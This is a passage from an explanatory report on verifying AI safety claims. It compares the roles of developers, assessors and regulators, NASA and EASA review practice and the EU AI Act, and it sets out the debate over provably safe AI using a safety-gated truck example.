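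| Independent assessor | Whatever the developer agrees to share, and any tests the assessor runs | It may never learn of failed experiments, and the developer often pays it |
| Regulator | Documents that the law lets it demand, and incident reports from many companies | It may lack the time or specialists to examine a model closely |

No one can confirm from the files alone that a braking trial used ordinary tyres on an ordinary road; someone has to attend the trial. An assessor who drives the test stops can check the tyres and road and measure the error rate without relying on the firm's records. The assessor can't check first-hand the training data that the contractor used last year.

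NASA gives its highest score for technical review only when outside reviewers assess the evidence and reproduce outcomes such as the validation results. A favourable independent review that doesn't reproduce outcomes earns level 3. NASA itself still decides whether to accept a model, since each programme sets its own acceptance criteria and a NASA technical authority approves them.

The EU AI Act relies more on developers. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, developers assess their own compliance, although the authorities that enforce the Act can demand access to the developers' training and test data. This access helps only if the authority has people who can interpret the data. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that authorities consider what they can review directly and what may need independent assessment.

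EASA also says that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if someone independently verifies all its output, but that a tool whose unchecked output affects safety should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. This advice covers tools that aviation organisations use, but the same reasoning applies to the truck. The proposer doesn't need to be certified because the gate checks every action it proposes, but the environment model needs the closest examination because the gate uses its predictions without checking them.

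A sensible division would have the firm sign for the data collection, the contractor for the training and the assessor for the test results, so that each signs only for what it is in a position to know. The regulator would set the acceptable error rate and inspect a sample of the work.

### The dispute over strong guarantees

Some researchers hope for much more than a 2% limit. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argue that even a superintelligent AI could not do what is provably impossible, so people should build systems whose safety they can prove. Both also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

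Andrew Dickson disputes this in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof is about symbols and applies to the world only as far as the symbols match it. Formal verification can work well for software, but the most serious threats from AI involve physical and biological systems. Nobody can model these systems precisely enough or measure their starting conditions in enough detail. The truck has a small version of this problem, because its stopping distance depends on the friction under its tyres when it brakes.

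Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered part of this objection. Their framework lets a world model include its own uncertainty, so the model doesn't have to be perfect. But their approach still requires evidence that the stated uncertainty is right, and Dickson doubts anyone can obtain that evidence for the hardest cases.

Practice in aviation supports some of his doubts. EASA considers formal methods promising for checking a network's robustness, but notes that in current research they appear limited to local evaluations of small regions around particular inputs. York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy adds that learned models are hard to analyse because people can't easily explain them, and that any verification depends on assumptions about the environment that are also difficult to check.

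The two sides are partly arguing about different tasks. An engineer could prove that the truck's gate never approves a stop in a closed cell, because that is a property of the code. Test stops can support a statistical limit on the model's errors on dry road. A guarantee against every way an advanced AI might cause a catastrophe would require a validated model of far more of the world, and neither a proof nor a signed dataset provides such a model.

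In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed to develop this approach and test it in specific applications. Managing an electricity grid, for example, is a much fairer test than AI safety as a whole, because engineers can list the operating conditions and compare the model's predictions with measurements.
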